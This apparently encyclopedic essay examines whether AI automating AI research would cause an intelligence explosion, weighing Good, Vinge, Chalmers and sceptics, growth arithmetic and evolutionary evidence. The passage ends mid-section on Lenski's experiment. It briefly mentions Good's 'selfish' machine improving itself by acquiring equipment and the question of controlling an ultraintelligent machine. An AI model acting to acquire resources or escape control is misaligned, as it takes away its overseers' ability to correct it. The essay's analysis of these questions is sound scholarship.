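# The intelligence explosion: whether superhuman researchers would set off runaway technological progress

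## The claim that smarter machines would speed up their own successors

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical period in which artificial intelligence (AI) systems speed up the development of better AI systems so much that years of progress take months or less. The British statistician I. J. Good described the idea in a 1958 lecture and named it in 1965. In 1993 Vernor Vinge, an American mathematician and science-fiction writer, compared it to a much earlier speedup, when creatures appeared that could test ideas in their heads instead of risking their lives to try them.

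Computer scientists theorised about such a runaway for decades. AI companies are now trying to bring about its first condition, the automation of AI research. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) report that AI systems already write most of the code inside the companies that build them. They judge that the evidence so far makes an explosion possible, though it is preliminary and mixed in places. Their co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two founders of modern neural-network research, and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies trying to automate AI research. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) notes that many researchers reject the idea of such an explosion.

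### Good's argument

Good gave his lecture at an IBM laboratory, mostly about the perceptron, an early artificial neural network. Near the end of *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good, 1959), he supposed that engineers had built a "good enough" machine for perhaps 100 million dollars and had set it to designing a better one. He thought an "explosion" would clearly follow. People would hand every problem of science and technology to the machines and would no longer need to work. The result might be a utopia or the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled matters, so the important thing was to give them the aim of serving human beings. He also expected little warning, because a mechanical brain would probably not be very useful until it came near some critical size, and soon after that there would be a great many very good ones.

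How fast is an explosion? Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, gave a rough measure: "far faster than has ever occurred before in any science", with medicine, for one, making giant strides every month. He allowed that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, though he bet against it. An editor of the volume added a note of doubt after the essay. Some problems might be so hard that even a very good artificial intelligence would take a very long time over them. (The editor's example was psychical research.)

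Later writers quote the version of the argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965), which defines such a machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Good argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine than any person could, and there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion that left human intelligence far behind. The argument requires each new machine to design a better one in turn, though Good did not spell out this repetition.

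Good then called the first ultraintelligent machine the last invention that people need ever make, on condition that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". The condition affects whether people could rely on the machine to make later inventions, but the argument for an explosion applies equally to a machine that nobody could control. Good also considered a machine too selfish to design its own replacement, and answered that it could still improve itself gradually by acquiring new equipment.

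Good gives little support for two steps in this argument. The first is that ultraintelligence lies close to ordinary intelligence. He guessed that if engineers could build a machine with the intellect of an ordinary person, they could probably build an ultraintelligent one for double the money. The second is that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow. A machine might be able to design a better one but take a long time to do it, or produce only a slight improvement. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) single out this second inference and reply that an explosion need not follow if new ideas get harder to find, or if the work runs short of something that smarter machines cannot replace.

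### Vinge's comparison

In *Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) quoted Good's paragraph and said it captured the essence of the runaway but did not pursue its most disturbing consequences. Vinge wrote that such a machine would not be humanity's tool, any more than people are the tools of rabbits, robins or chimpanzees.

Vernor Vinge argued that progress will be much faster when greater-than-human intelligence drives it. He saw no reason why that progress should not include the creation of still more intelligent entities, on a still shorter time scale. So far, this adds only a claim about timing to I. J. Good's loop, in which intelligent machines design more intelligent ones.

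Vinge supported the claim with an analogy to evolution, "the best analogy I see". Other animals also find new ways to cope with their problems, but mostly only at the pace of natural selection, in which "the world acts as its own simulator". Natural selection changes a population because some heritable variants leave more offspring than others. A thicker coat, for example, is tested by whether the animals that grow it survive the winter, and each test takes a good part of a lifetime. Humans can instead model the world in their heads and run "what-if's". Someone who wants to ford a river can imagine three crossings and reject two without trying them. Vinge wrote that this lets humans solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection could, though he did not say how he arrived at the figure. He argued that machines would run the same simulations much faster still, which would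 take humanity into a regime as different from its past as humans are from the lower animals.

Good had touched on the same contrast in his 1958 lecture, where he called natural evolution "extremely wasteful and blind" and compared it with artificial selection, which people can direct intelligently. He wanted only to show that engineers might build a brain much faster than evolution had, while Vinge based a forecast on the contrast.

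One weakness of the claim as a forecast is that speeding up thought experiments differs from replacing real trials with imagined ones. When people test an idea in their heads instead of in the world, a bad idea wastes a minute and kills nobody. A machine that runs thought experiments faster is using the same method at a higher speed. Vinge distinguished a faster mind from a better one, and thought the better one more important. A thought experiment is also only as good as the model of the world behind it, so even a very fast thinker must sometimes check its conclusions against the world. In AI research, that check is usually an experiment on a computer.

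### What AI researchers do, and what computing power does for them

Today's leading AI systems are neural networks, very large collections of numbers that a computer adjusts little by little until the network does well on its training material. Researchers improve them in a cycle. They come up with an idea, such as a new way to arrange the network or clean the data, write the code, and test it, often on networks far smaller than the one they plan to build. They then use what works in the training run for the next model. That run can now take three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) divides the work similarly, into software engineering, machine-learning experiments, replicating earlier research, and generating ideas and choosing among them.

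Computing power, or compute, enters this cycle at three points. Experimental compute is used to try out ideas, training compute to produce the final model, and inference compute to run finished models. Some of those models may work as researchers, so inference compute determines how many automated researchers a company can employ. Chan and colleagues estimate that number for OpenAI, which has enough inference compute to produce roughly ten trillion tokens a day (tokens are the word fragments that language models read and write). In one set of research tests, models used about 500,000 tokens on tasks with an eight-hour limit. Dividing the daily total by this figure gives some 20 million researchers, though they say the estimate could be off by a factor of ten either way. It assumes expert-level AI systems that need no more compute to run than present ones, and it doesn't account for whether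 there would be enough experimental compute for them all to test their ideas.

Better AI can come from hardware, meaning more and faster chips, or from software, meaning better methods, code and data. Researchers measure much of the progress in software as algorithmic efficiency, which is how little compute it takes to reach a given level of capability. By one measure that Cunningham and colleagues use, better algorithms made the training needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 language model, at predicting text fall by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. Software matters most to the argument because a company can set an improved model to work on its successor almost at once, while better chips take longer because factories have to make them.

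### Four things that share a name

Writers use "recursive self-improvement" for several different situations, and a good deal of the disagreement comes from sliding between them.

The mildest form of recursive self-improvement is AI helping with AI research. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, uses the term this broadly, to cover everything from people doing nearly all the work to AI doing all of it, whether the gains explode or quickly fizzle out. By that definition, it has been happening for years. Researchers used AI to find better training methods in 2016 and a more efficient way of multiplying matrices in 2022. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), a paper on the passage from human-level to superhuman AI, points out that "self" has no philosophical meaning here and means only that the process feeds back into itself. Older technologies have done this too. Better chips, for example,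 run better software for designing chips.

Full automation is a much stronger condition. According to Cunningham and colleagues, it requires AI that can independently make technological improvements at least equal to those of human researchers, at the same cost. They add that people might keep their jobs even then, because of regulation or slow adoption.

Neither condition guarantees self-sustaining acceleration, in which progress keeps speeding up even when human labour and computing power stop growing. Suppose that AI does all the research, and that each doubling of algorithmic efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many automated researchers. If the next doubling takes three times as much work as the last, the doubled workforce needs one and a half times as long, and progress slows down despite full automation. If it takes only one and a half times as much work, they need three-quarters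 of the time, and progress speeds up. Economists call the number of times algorithmic efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles the returns to research, or *r*. With everything automated and no other input running short, progress speeds up when *r* is above one and slows when it is below. Even an *r* above one may not produce an explosion, since progress could speed up very gradually or only briefly.

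The most extreme claim is that growth would reach infinity in finite time, and Cunningham and colleagues reserve "intelligence explosion" for it. Ord illustrates it with a toy model that the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff published in 1985. In the model, computing speed first doubles in two years, and machines do the research, working twice as fast after every doubling. The second doubling therefore takes one year, the third takes six months, and infinitely many fit into four years. Mathematicians call the end point a singularity, a word Vinge used more loosely for a point where the old models of human affairs no longer hold. Ord is not sure that anyone in the field expects a real machine to reach infinity; people who use these models generally assume that actual growth will depart from the curve before then. He also shows that growth can outpace every exponential without ever becoming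 infinite. The weaker claim, that years of progress would happen in months, is the one worth testing because people could in principle observe it.

### The claim in four steps

Taken apart, the claim that superhuman researchers would set off runaway technological progress has four steps:

1. Machines come to match the best human AI researchers.
2. Those machines improve their successors.
3. Each round of improvement comes sooner than the last, or is larger.
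4. Faster progress in AI carries over to technology in general.

Good assumed that the machine exists, and its ability to design a better one follows from his definition. He asserted that progress would speed up, and he assumed that the machines' ability would carry over to solving all the problems of science. Vinge, by contrast, described a world in which this progress stops. Hardware would stop improving because nobody had managed to automate the design work behind it, leaving some very powerful computers and no way to improve them further.

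The most direct way to test whether machines match the best researchers is to give AI systems and human experts the same research tasks, though such tests favour work that can be finished in hours or days and scored clearly. Measurements from inside AI companies are better evidence of whether machines improve their successors, but outsiders can seldom check them.

Whether smarter machines would speed up their own successors is the hardest step to settle. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that AI progress is not yet accelerating itself, although the feedback loop seems to be getting stronger. Growth models give the condition for such acceleration, and the historical record of how much more research each further advance has required can be used to estimate whether it holds. The time and compute needed for experiments and training runs may slow the loop even where the record looks favourable.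 Biology, and experiments comparing planning with trial and error, can test Vinge's claim about how much faster it is to think something through than to try it in the world, but they cannot show whether a faster thinker would find each new improvement harder to reach than the last.

The facts that bear on whether faster progress in AI would carry over to technology in general lie mostly outside computing. Chan and colleagues take an explosion in AI seriously, but accept that even generally superhuman systems might not speed up technology very much, because scientific experiments, supply chains for special materials and regulation take time. Arguments from first principles apply to all four steps. Surveys of AI researchers and forecasters do too, but their answers are judgements about the other evidence and add no new observations.

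## Arguments from first principles for and against a runaway

I. J. Good's premise supports a weaker conclusion than the intelligence explosion he inferred from it. A machine that designs machines better than people do can produce a better one, but the premise doesn't establish how much better the new machine would be, how long it would take to design, or whether it could improve on itself by the same amount.

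### Chalmers's reconstruction

The philosopher David Chalmers tried to supply the missing steps. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, argued from three premises:

1. Within centuries, people will build AI at least as intelligent as an average human.
2. Within decades of that, there will be AI more intelligent than any human.
3. Within decades of that, there will be AI as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

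Chalmers qualified all three premises by assuming that nothing prevents intelligent systems from using their ability to create others. War, a shortage of resources, or a decision by people or machines to stop could prevent it, and he thought such a decision was the most likely obstacle. His generous time limits make the premises easier to accept, but they also weaken the conclusion, because a superintelligence that took decades to emerge from human-level AI would be momentous but not an explosion.

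Chalmers gave two arguments for the first premise. The first was that the brain is a machine, and people will in time be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. The second was that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have some, should be able to do it faster. In *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012), he now gave the evolutionary argument only a supporting role, partly because Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom had pointed out that intelligent beings will always find that evolution produced intelligence on their own planet, however rarely it does so elsewhere.

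The second premise depends on how people build the first human-level AI. Chalmers called a method extendible if people can easily improve it to get more intelligent systems. Having children produces human-level intelligence, but getting better at it does not produce geniuses. Copying a brain more exactly also stops increasing intelligence at some point. Today's leading systems come from machine learning, which is extendible because engineers can improve the learning procedure or run it for longer.

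The third premise introduces Good's loop. It rests on what Chalmers called the proportionality thesis, that a gain in intelligence always yields a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. Let *G*(*x*) be the intelligence of a system *x*, and let *G*′(*x*) be the intelligence of the best system that *x* can design. The thesis is that whenever *a* is more intelligent than *b*, *G*′(*a*)/*G*′(*b*) is at least as large as *G*(*a*)/*G*(*b*). If people can build a machine 10% more intelligent than themselves, that machine can build one at least 10% more intelligent than itself, and so on. After *n* generations, intelligence has grown by a factor of at least 1.1 to the power *n*. It is enough for the thesis to hold for one kind of system over perhaps a hundred generations.

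The thesis also depends on how intelligence is measured. Chalmers conceded that if the argument succeeds on one measure, it will almost certainly fail on another, such as the logarithm of the first. He suggested replacing intelligence with any ability that helps to create more of itself, such as programming skill. The argument then needs separate support for the claim that better programming brings other abilities, such as scientific skill, because a runaway in programming alone would matter much less.

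To support the thesis, Chalmers pointed to Alan Turing, the British mathematician who helped to found computer science. The difference in design ability between Turing and an average person seems small, he wrote, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person would have designed nothing of importance. David Thorstad, also a philosopher, replied in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024) that this is a single observation from the start of computing, when easy discoveries were plentiful, so it cannot show that returns stay high through many rounds of improvement. He added that some of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than he was but much worse at designing machines, and that Turing's computers may have had no ability to design anything. These criticisms succeed. The Turing example makes it plausible that talent matters a great deal in design, but the thesis is about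 what happens over a succession of designers.

A teacher in one of Chalmers's audiences applied Good's argument to teaching. A superteacher would be someone who surpasses all existing teachers. Since teaching teachers is a kind of teaching, a superteacher could train still better teachers, and there would unquestionably be a "teaching explosion". Hardly anyone expects one. Chalmers answered that a teacher who is 10% better may not produce pupils who are 10% better, and that the limits of the human brain may make returns diminish. Someone who designs AI can change the machine's equivalent of the brain, which teachers cannot do with their pupils. That difference is real, but it is a fact about AI and teaching. Good's argument has the same form in both cases, so its form alone does not establish the conclusion.

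### The arithmetic of shrinking intervals and shrinking gains

Even if proportionality holds, it does not determine how fast intelligence grows. Suppose each generation of machines is 10% more intelligent than the last. Intelligence then reaches 100 times its starting value, a threshold Chalmers mentions as an example, after 49 generations. The table shows how long those 49 generations take under different assumptions.

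| Years per generation | Gain per generation | Time to reach 100 times the start | Infinite at a finite date? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 2, ... | 10% each time | 98 years | No |
| 2, 1, 1/2, 1/4, ... | 10% each time | Just under 4 years | Yes, at 4 years |
| 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, ... | 10% each time | About 4.5 years | No |
| 2, 1, 1/2, 1/4, ..., plus 3 months each | 10% each time | About 16 years | No |
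| 2, 1, 1/2, 1/4, ... | 10%, 5%, 2.5%, ... | Never | No |

If each generation takes a steady two years, the proportionality thesis is true, but growth is ordinary compound growth that takes most of a century. Chalmers therefore had to add faster hardware to his argument to support the "soon" in his conclusion.

If each generation takes half as long as the one before, as in Ray Solomonoff's toy model of 1985, the total time stays below a fixed limit. The sum 2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + ... never exceeds 4, however many generations it includes. Chalmers quotes a 1996 version by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI who later worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and has since marked the article as obsolete.

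In the third row, the intervals also keep shrinking, but 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... grows without limit, so only finitely many generations have passed by any given date. This hardly matters in practice, since the machines reach 100 times their starting level only about half a year later than in the second row. The third row is also easier to believe, because its 49th generation takes about a week, while the second row's takes less than a millionth of a second. Rejecting growth to infinity is therefore not enough to rule out an explosion.

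The fourth row adds a fixed delay of three months to every generation, about as long as a large training run takes today. The same progress then takes about 16 years. The physicist and novelist Gregory Benford made the general point in 1998, when the economist Robin Hanson gathered comments on Vinge's essay, that "every singularity can be made non-singular by a simple resistive term". With a delay of only one week, the 49 generations would take less than five years.

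In the last row, each machine designs a better one, and does it sooner than the last, but the gains of 10%, 5%, 2.5% and so on compound to a total of only about 21%, where intelligence levels off. An explosion therefore requires more than each machine building a better one. The AI researcher Drew McDermott raised this objection to Chalmers, who answered that his argument stipulates a minimum improvement in every generation. That defends the argument's logic, but a sceptic doubts that every generation would achieve the minimum. Chalmers accepted that his case may depend largely on the proportionality thesis, and was mildly disappointed that none of the commentators on his paper had focused on it.

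In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) asked what returns a machine gets on cognitive reinvestment, that is, how much more thinking it gains by spending its thinking on improving its own thinking. In one case he described, returns grow only with the logarithm of the work. If 1,000 units of work return their natural logarithm, about 6.9 units, then adding those 6.9 to the original work raises the return by only a tenth of a percent. At the other extreme, each unit of improvement yields much more than one further unit, and the process runs away.

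Yudkowsky illustrated the question with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron led, on average, to 1.0006 new ones, and the reaction doubled every two minutes. A small share of those neutrons came out late, and without them the reaction would have died down. If the neutrons released immediately, called prompt neutrons, had reached 1.0006 on their own, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second. Each round would have multiplied the neutrons by the same amount, but shorter rounds would have made growth about a thousand times faster. The example shows why the size of each improvement and the wait for it need separate estimates, though Yudkowsky did not offer it as evidence about AI.

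### Faster thought and better thought

A machine researcher could outdo people by thinking faster, which Vinge called weak superhumanity, or by thinking better thoughts, which he called strong superhumanity. To show the difference, he imagined running a dog's mind at very high speed and asked whether a thousand years of a dog's life would add up to any human insight. Bostrom called the faster kind "speed superintelligence" in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*.

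Vinge's example of a sped-up dog mind shows that speed cannot supply an ability that a mind lacks altogether. But it is a poor guide to what a sped-up human researcher could do, because people went from Newton's mechanics to quantum physics in about 250 years with roughly the same brains. If a thousand years of human research would produce better AI, a researcher who could do the thinking in one year would produce much of that improvement sooner. Whether all of it would come sooner depends on how much of the thousand years would be spent thinking.

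A researcher who thought like a very good human, but a thousand times faster, would get through a working year of 2,000 hours in two hours. It could prove theorems, read a whole field's literature in an afternoon, and write and check long programs in an hour. It could also plan each experiment far more carefully than anyone now has time for, so it might need fewer experiments. But the computers running those experiments would be no faster, so a one-week experiment would feel like 19 years of waiting, and a three-month training run like 250 years.

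How much a faster researcher speeds up a whole project depends on the share of the project spent waiting. If a tenth of the project is waiting, a thousandfold speedup of the rest makes the project about ten times faster. If half of it is waiting, the project becomes only about twice as fast, and a millionfold speedup would hardly improve on that. A fast researcher can fill the waiting time by working on other ideas, but those ideas need experiments too.

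Chalmers thought speed mattered more. He argued that even if intelligence had nearly reached its ceiling, one could imagine a being that achieved in a second what hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project achieved in five years. He thought such a being would be about as far beyond us as we are beyond a dog. But the project's scientists spent part of those years waiting while thousands of workers built and ran plants to produce uranium and plutonium, and a being that could do all the thinking in a second would still have had to wait for those materials.

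Max More, a philosopher who took part in the 1998 exchange, doubted that speed would even help much with the thinking. Communities of human scientists can already divide a problem among themselves, he wrote, and they had not yet found a way to make anyone much smarter. He argued that without fundamentally better ideas about intelligence, a few superfast minds would change little, and millions working together would bring impressive improvements but no break with the past, "a Surge, not a Singularity". More was right that people already work in parallel, but some work has to happen in order because each question arises from the previous result. Adding scientists does little to speed up such work, whereas faster thinking would shorten the part of each step that consists of thought.

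Better thinking has no such obvious limit. A researcher with better judgement might see that an experiment is unnecessary, or find the one experiment that settles a question where others would run fifty, which would reduce the time spent waiting for results. But nobody can work out from first principles how much better judgement could get, so the case for an explosion through better thinking is harder to quantify or refute than the case for one through faster thinking.

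### Whether civilisation has already run the experiment

The AI researcher François Chollet argued in a 2017 essay that an intelligence explosion is impossible. Crivello's *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants* quotes his main points. Chollet holds that intelligence depends on its situation and that there is no such thing as general intelligence. In his view, a brain is one part of a system that includes a body, an environment, other people and a culture. The environment, rather than the brain, currently limits human intelligence, so a better brain alone would achieve little. Most of what people call human intelligence lies outside any single head, in civilisation. Chollet expected that intelligence to keep growing with the help of AI but, as Mind Matters (2018) reported, at the same linear pace as other scientific achievements. His argument raises the question of why machines would set off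 an explosion when civilisation has improved its own tools for thought for centuries without one.

In MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), Yudkowsky responded to Chollet's complaint that believers treat intelligence as a superpower that lets its holders reshape their surroundings. Yudkowsky wrote that this describes humans well from a chimpanzee's point of view, and that the technology of 2017 might look like magic to someone from 1517. The chimpanzee comparison is evidence that a different brain can matter enormously. But the comparison with 1517 favours Chollet, because brains were about as good then as in 2017, and five centuries of accumulated culture made the difference. Yudkowsky also noted that programs had recently improved quickly at the board game Go without redesigning themselves. This shows that AI can advance abruptly, but it doesn't support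 the argument for a self-improvement loop.

Chalmers had already answered commentators who raised a similar objection, that AI would lack the body and culture on which human intelligence depends. He replied that if these things matter, engineers can supply them by giving AI systems robot bodies and having them live among other intelligent systems. A large group of automated researchers that shared code and results would have something like a scientific culture from the start. This answers the worry that a machine would be a brain in isolation, but not Chollet's claim that the environment sets the pace. For an automated researcher, the most important part of that environment is the computers on which it tests ideas.

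In his 2013 paper, Yudkowsky gave a more direct answer than he gave Chollet to the objection that no explosion has happened so far. People have reinvested the gains from farming, science and computers in better tools and schools, but they could never use those gains to enlarge their brains, speed up their neurons or rewrite the procedures their neurons carry out. Civilisation's feedback loop has therefore always run through the same human brain, which an AI system's loop need not do. This is a good reason not to treat history as a test of the AI loop, though it gives no reason to think that loop would be strong.

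Hanson argued in 1998 that becoming smarter gets harder along the way because people tend to make the easiest improvements first. He granted that an engineer who repeatedly made himself 1% smarter would become infinitely smart in finite time if each step stayed equally hard. In practice, students learn how to learn, but further schooling brings smaller benefits. Average IQ scores rose steadily through the twentieth century without speeding up. Computers made chip designers far more capable, but chips kept improving at the usual rate because the design problems had become harder. Hanson added that cheaper thinking would raise the world's output once, like any other fall in costs, but would not by itself make output grow faster afterward.

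The last point holds for a single improvement. In Good's loop, each improvement helps to produce the next, so the one-time jumps could come faster and faster. Hanson's examples are evidence that they need not, but the feedback in all of them was weak. A rise in IQ scores does little to cause the next rise, and computers took over only part of a chip designer's work. Hanson still expects large changes. According to Yudkowsky, he predicted in another 1998 paper that machine intelligence would let the world economy double every month to every year.

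### Thorstad's case against the growth assumptions

Thorstad made the sceptical case more systematically. He granted that machines might approach human intelligence and improve themselves, and disputed only the claim that their intelligence would then grow at an accelerating rate until it was orders of magnitude beyond ours. He argued that such a strong claim requires equally strong evidence. He cited a 1960 model in which the world's population would keep growing until it became infinite in 2026, whereas population growth actually slowed.

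The reply is that growth can go a long way before it slows. The world's population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, while its growth still looked explosive. Every real process of growth levels off eventually, so the question is how far AI would improve first. Chalmers saw little reason to think that evolution had recently brought human minds close to the limit of what is possible. If he is right, AI could improve well past the human level, but that doesn't show it would do so quickly.

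Thorstad also argued that good ideas become harder to find. He compared research to fishing in a deep pond, where the easy fish are caught first and each further catch takes longer. Automated researchers would face the same difficulty, because it comes from the problem rather than from whoever is working on it. Even a slow decline in research productivity would add up to a very large one over many rounds of improvement.

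But a growing number of researchers can make faster progress even as ideas get harder to find, and better AI increases that number by letting the same chips run more researchers. Which effect is stronger depends on the returns to research, *r*. Thorstad is right that ideas get harder to find, and most people who defend an explosion agree with him. He also allowed that this might not be a severe obstacle to research that goes "a hop, skip or a jump beyond current knowledge". A decade of AI progress in one year would be a smaller leap than the one he argues against, but it would still be an explosion in the sense that years of progress would take months.

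Thorstad's argument about bottlenecks uses the same arithmetic as the example of the waiting researcher. If engineers can speed up nine-tenths of a process but not the rest, the whole becomes at most ten times faster. He concluded that one stubborn bottleneck is enough to slow the growth down. Such a bottleneck does rule out unlimited acceleration, but a tenfold speedup would still fit ten years of progress into one. A bottleneck of that size would therefore cap an explosion without preventing it, while one that took up half of the process would limit the speedup to a factor of two and leave very little of the explosion. Yudkowsky noted that an intelligent system, unlike a pile of uranium, will try to get around whatever is holding it back. How far it can do so depends on whether the scarce input has a substitute, which varies from case to case.

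Thorstad also doubted that intelligence grows as fast as the quantities engineers improve. The number of transistors on a leading chip grew 33 million times between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. He reported that exponential growth in computing power has brought at best linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction. This pattern depends partly on the choice of scale. Chess and Go ratings are designed so that every 400 points multiply the expected odds of winning by ten, so a linear rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds. Chalmers had warned that an argument about growth can succeed on one scale and fail on another. For the loop, the useful scale is how much a system adds to AI research, which none of these tasks measures.

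Finally, Thorstad criticized the growth model in Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. In that model, the rate at which intelligence grows is the effort put into improving a system divided by the difficulty of improving it. If effort rises in step with intelligence and the difficulty stays the same, growth is exponential. To get growth to infinity, Bostrom supposed that the difficulty falls as the system becomes more capable. He inferred this from the steady doubling of computer performance, which he took to have come from roughly constant effort. Thorstad pointed out that the effort behind each doubling of chip density rose about eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014, so improvement was getting harder and Bostrom's evidence doesn't support growth to infinity.

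Thorstad thought exponential growth was often too slow to count as an explosion, since a thousandfold gain takes 20 years if intelligence doubles every two years. But the same gain would take only 20 months if intelligence doubled every two months, and his objections to infinite growth do not show which rate to expect.

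## Biological evidence on how fast natural selection solves problems

Vinge based his forecast on how much faster humans solve problems than natural selection does. Biologists have calculated how fast selection can work and have observed it in the laboratory. Their results show which of the causes that slow selection would also slow a thinking creature. Yudkowsky also reads the history of the human brain as evidence that brains did not become much harder to improve as they got better.

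### What a trial costs

Natural selection cannot simulate a variant, so it can test one only in a living organism. Watkins and Buttkewitz (2014), who treat evolution as a form of learning, describe each organism as an experiment whose result is its lifetime reproductive success. A trial therefore takes roughly one generation, which is a few hours for bacteria in a laboratory flask and about 25 years for people. An organism with a failed variant dies or loses its offspring.

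An animal's failure to reproduce also doesn't reveal which trait caused it. A gazelle born with sharper eyes and a weak heart may die of heart failure before it can pass on its eyesight. An engineer would keep the eyes and repair the heart, but selection acts only on how many offspring the whole animal leaves.

Natural selection cannot favor a change that does harm now but would help later. Yudkowsky gives the example of the freely rotating wheel, which is very efficient but has evolved only a handful of times, once in a molecule that cells use to make their fuel. Larger wheels would have to evolve through intermediate forms that give an animal no advantage. An engineer can picture the finished wheel and work through useless stages to build it.

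Natural selection has two great strengths. It runs a huge number of trials at once, since every member of a species is a trial. It also tests them in the real world, which avoids modelling errors such as overlooking the wind when testing a bridge design in one's head.

The test is accurate only on average, though. Population geneticists write *s* for a mutation's advantage, meaning that its bearers leave 1 + *s* times as many offspring as the average. A new mutation has only about a 2*s* chance of spreading through the whole population, because most new mutations vanish by bad luck while they are still rare. If it does spread, it takes about 2 ln(*N*)/*s* generations in a population of *N*. Yudkowsky calculates that a mutation with a 3% advantage takes 875 generations to spread through a population of half a million. By the same formulas, it has a 94% chance of disappearing. At 25 years a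 generation, the spread takes about 22,000 years, not counting the time before the mutation first appears.

### The price in deaths

The British geneticist J. B. S. Haldane asked in 1957 how many deaths it takes to replace one gene with a better one. He found that the total hardly depends on how strong selection is, unless it is very intense. Under stronger selection, more individuals die in each generation, but the replacement takes fewer generations.

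In the simplest case, the number of deaths needed for a better gene to replace a worse one doesn't depend on the size of its advantage, *s*. If *p* is the share of the population that carries the better gene, *p* rises by *sp*(1 − *p*) per generation, while a share *s*(1 − *p*) of the population dies for lack of the gene. Dividing the deaths by the gain leaves 1/*p*, so *s* drops out. Adding this up as *p* rises from its starting value *p*₀ to nearly one gives total deaths of ln(1/*p*₀) times the population size. If one individual in a million has the gene at the start, the total is about 14 times the population size. In organisms with two copies of each gene, it is about twice that if each copy gives half the advantage. Haldane took 30 times the population size as a typical figure. If about a tenth of each generation dies this way, one replacement takes about 300 generations.

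At Haldane's rate of one gene replacement per 300 generations, a difference of 1,000 genes might need 300,000 generations, as the encyclopedia article *Haldane's dilemma* notes. Walter ReMine, a critic of evolution, calculated that if humans and apes separated ten million years ago, only 1,667 replacements could have happened since, and argued that this was far too few. *Claim CB121*, from TalkOrigins' archive of answers to creationist arguments, replies that Haldane made invalid simplifying assumptions. One was that two replacements take twice as long as one, but a single death can remove several inferior genes together.

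Other biologists have kept Haldane's idea of a cost but treated his number as less exact. Kimura and Crow, in *Natural selection and gene substitution*, defended the cost as meaningful when stated in proportions of genes instead of numbers of individuals. Felsenstein argued that a good mutation imposes no cost if the environment stays the same. In his account, the cost arises when the environment changes and makes the common gene a poor one, and a species that cannot bear that cost dies out instead of adapting more slowly. Darlington thought Haldane's figure was too high, but still found the costs so heavy that complex organisms never finish adapting, and most species are, most of the time, just a little better than their competitors. The figure of 300 generations is therefore only a rough guide for one gene under moderate selection.

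### Bits per generation

A more general measure of the speed of selection is how much information about what works a species can gain in a generation. One bit is the information needed to halve the number of possibilities. Yudkowsky's essay *Natural Selection’s Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* considers a species in which each couple has 16 children, two of whom survive to reproduce. Going from 16 to two takes three halvings, so the species can gain at most three bits per generation, which the essay calls the speed limit on evolution. Yudkowsky later added that a simulation had failed to match his result.

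In 1999 the physicist David MacKay published a model of how a species can do better. If new variation comes only from mutation, the population gains at most about one bit of information per generation, but if parents also shuffle their genes together, the gain can be on the order of the square root of *G* bits, where *G* is the genome's size in bits.

Suppose a genome is a row of 10,000 switches, each of which is better on than off, and every organism starts with each switch set at random. Organisms will have about 5,000 switches on, typically give or take 50. If only the better half of the population breeds, the parents will have about 40 more switches on than the population average. Sexual reproduction then recombines the parents' switches, so some children again do much better than others, and the next round of selection brings another large gain. Without sex, children are copies of one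 parent with a few mutations. Once the descendants of the best organism have taken over, the original differences are gone and further progress depends on new mutations, which add roughly one switch per generation.

Sex helps natural selection because offspring can inherit two good mutations that arose in different individuals. In a species without sex, the descendants of an individual with one of the mutations eventually displace the descendants of the individual with the other.

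MacKay's larger figure depends on every switch adding the same amount regardless of the others. In real organisms the value of a gene often depends on other genes, and shuffling breaks up good combinations as well as making them. In *Precision of adaptation*, the computer scientist Chris Watkins also gives sexual evolution a much higher capacity for information than asexual evolution, but only if a trait is spread over many genes. Under less favourable assumptions, the limit is a small fraction of a bit per generation even with sex. Motoo Kimura estimated that selection has stored about 100 million bits since the Cambrian period began more than 500 million years ago. That is about 12 megabytes, or roughly one bit every five years.

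These figures make it easy to believe Vinge's claim that humans can solve many problems "thousands of times faster" than natural selection, at least for animals that live as long as people do. But they do not confirm it, because nobody has measured human problem-solving on the same scale.

### Lenski's twelve populations

Richard Lenski, a biologist at Michigan State University, began the longest-running experiment on evolution in 1988. He founded twelve populations of the gut bacterium *E. coli* from a single ancestor, each in its own flask. National Geographic's *History restricts and guides the evolution of innovations* describes how the bacteria are moved into fresh broth every day. The laboratory also freezes samples every 500 generations, which the researchers can revive to restart evolution from that point.

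The broth contains a little glucose, which limits how much the bacteria can grow, and plenty of citrate, which *E. coli* cannot eat when oxygen is present. A bacterium that could eat citrate would have a large food supply to itself. Blount, Borland and Lenski (2008) reported in *Historical contingency and the evolution of a key innovation* that no population acquired this ability for more than 30,000 generations, although billions of mutations had occurred in each. One population had it by generation 31,500, after about 15 years.

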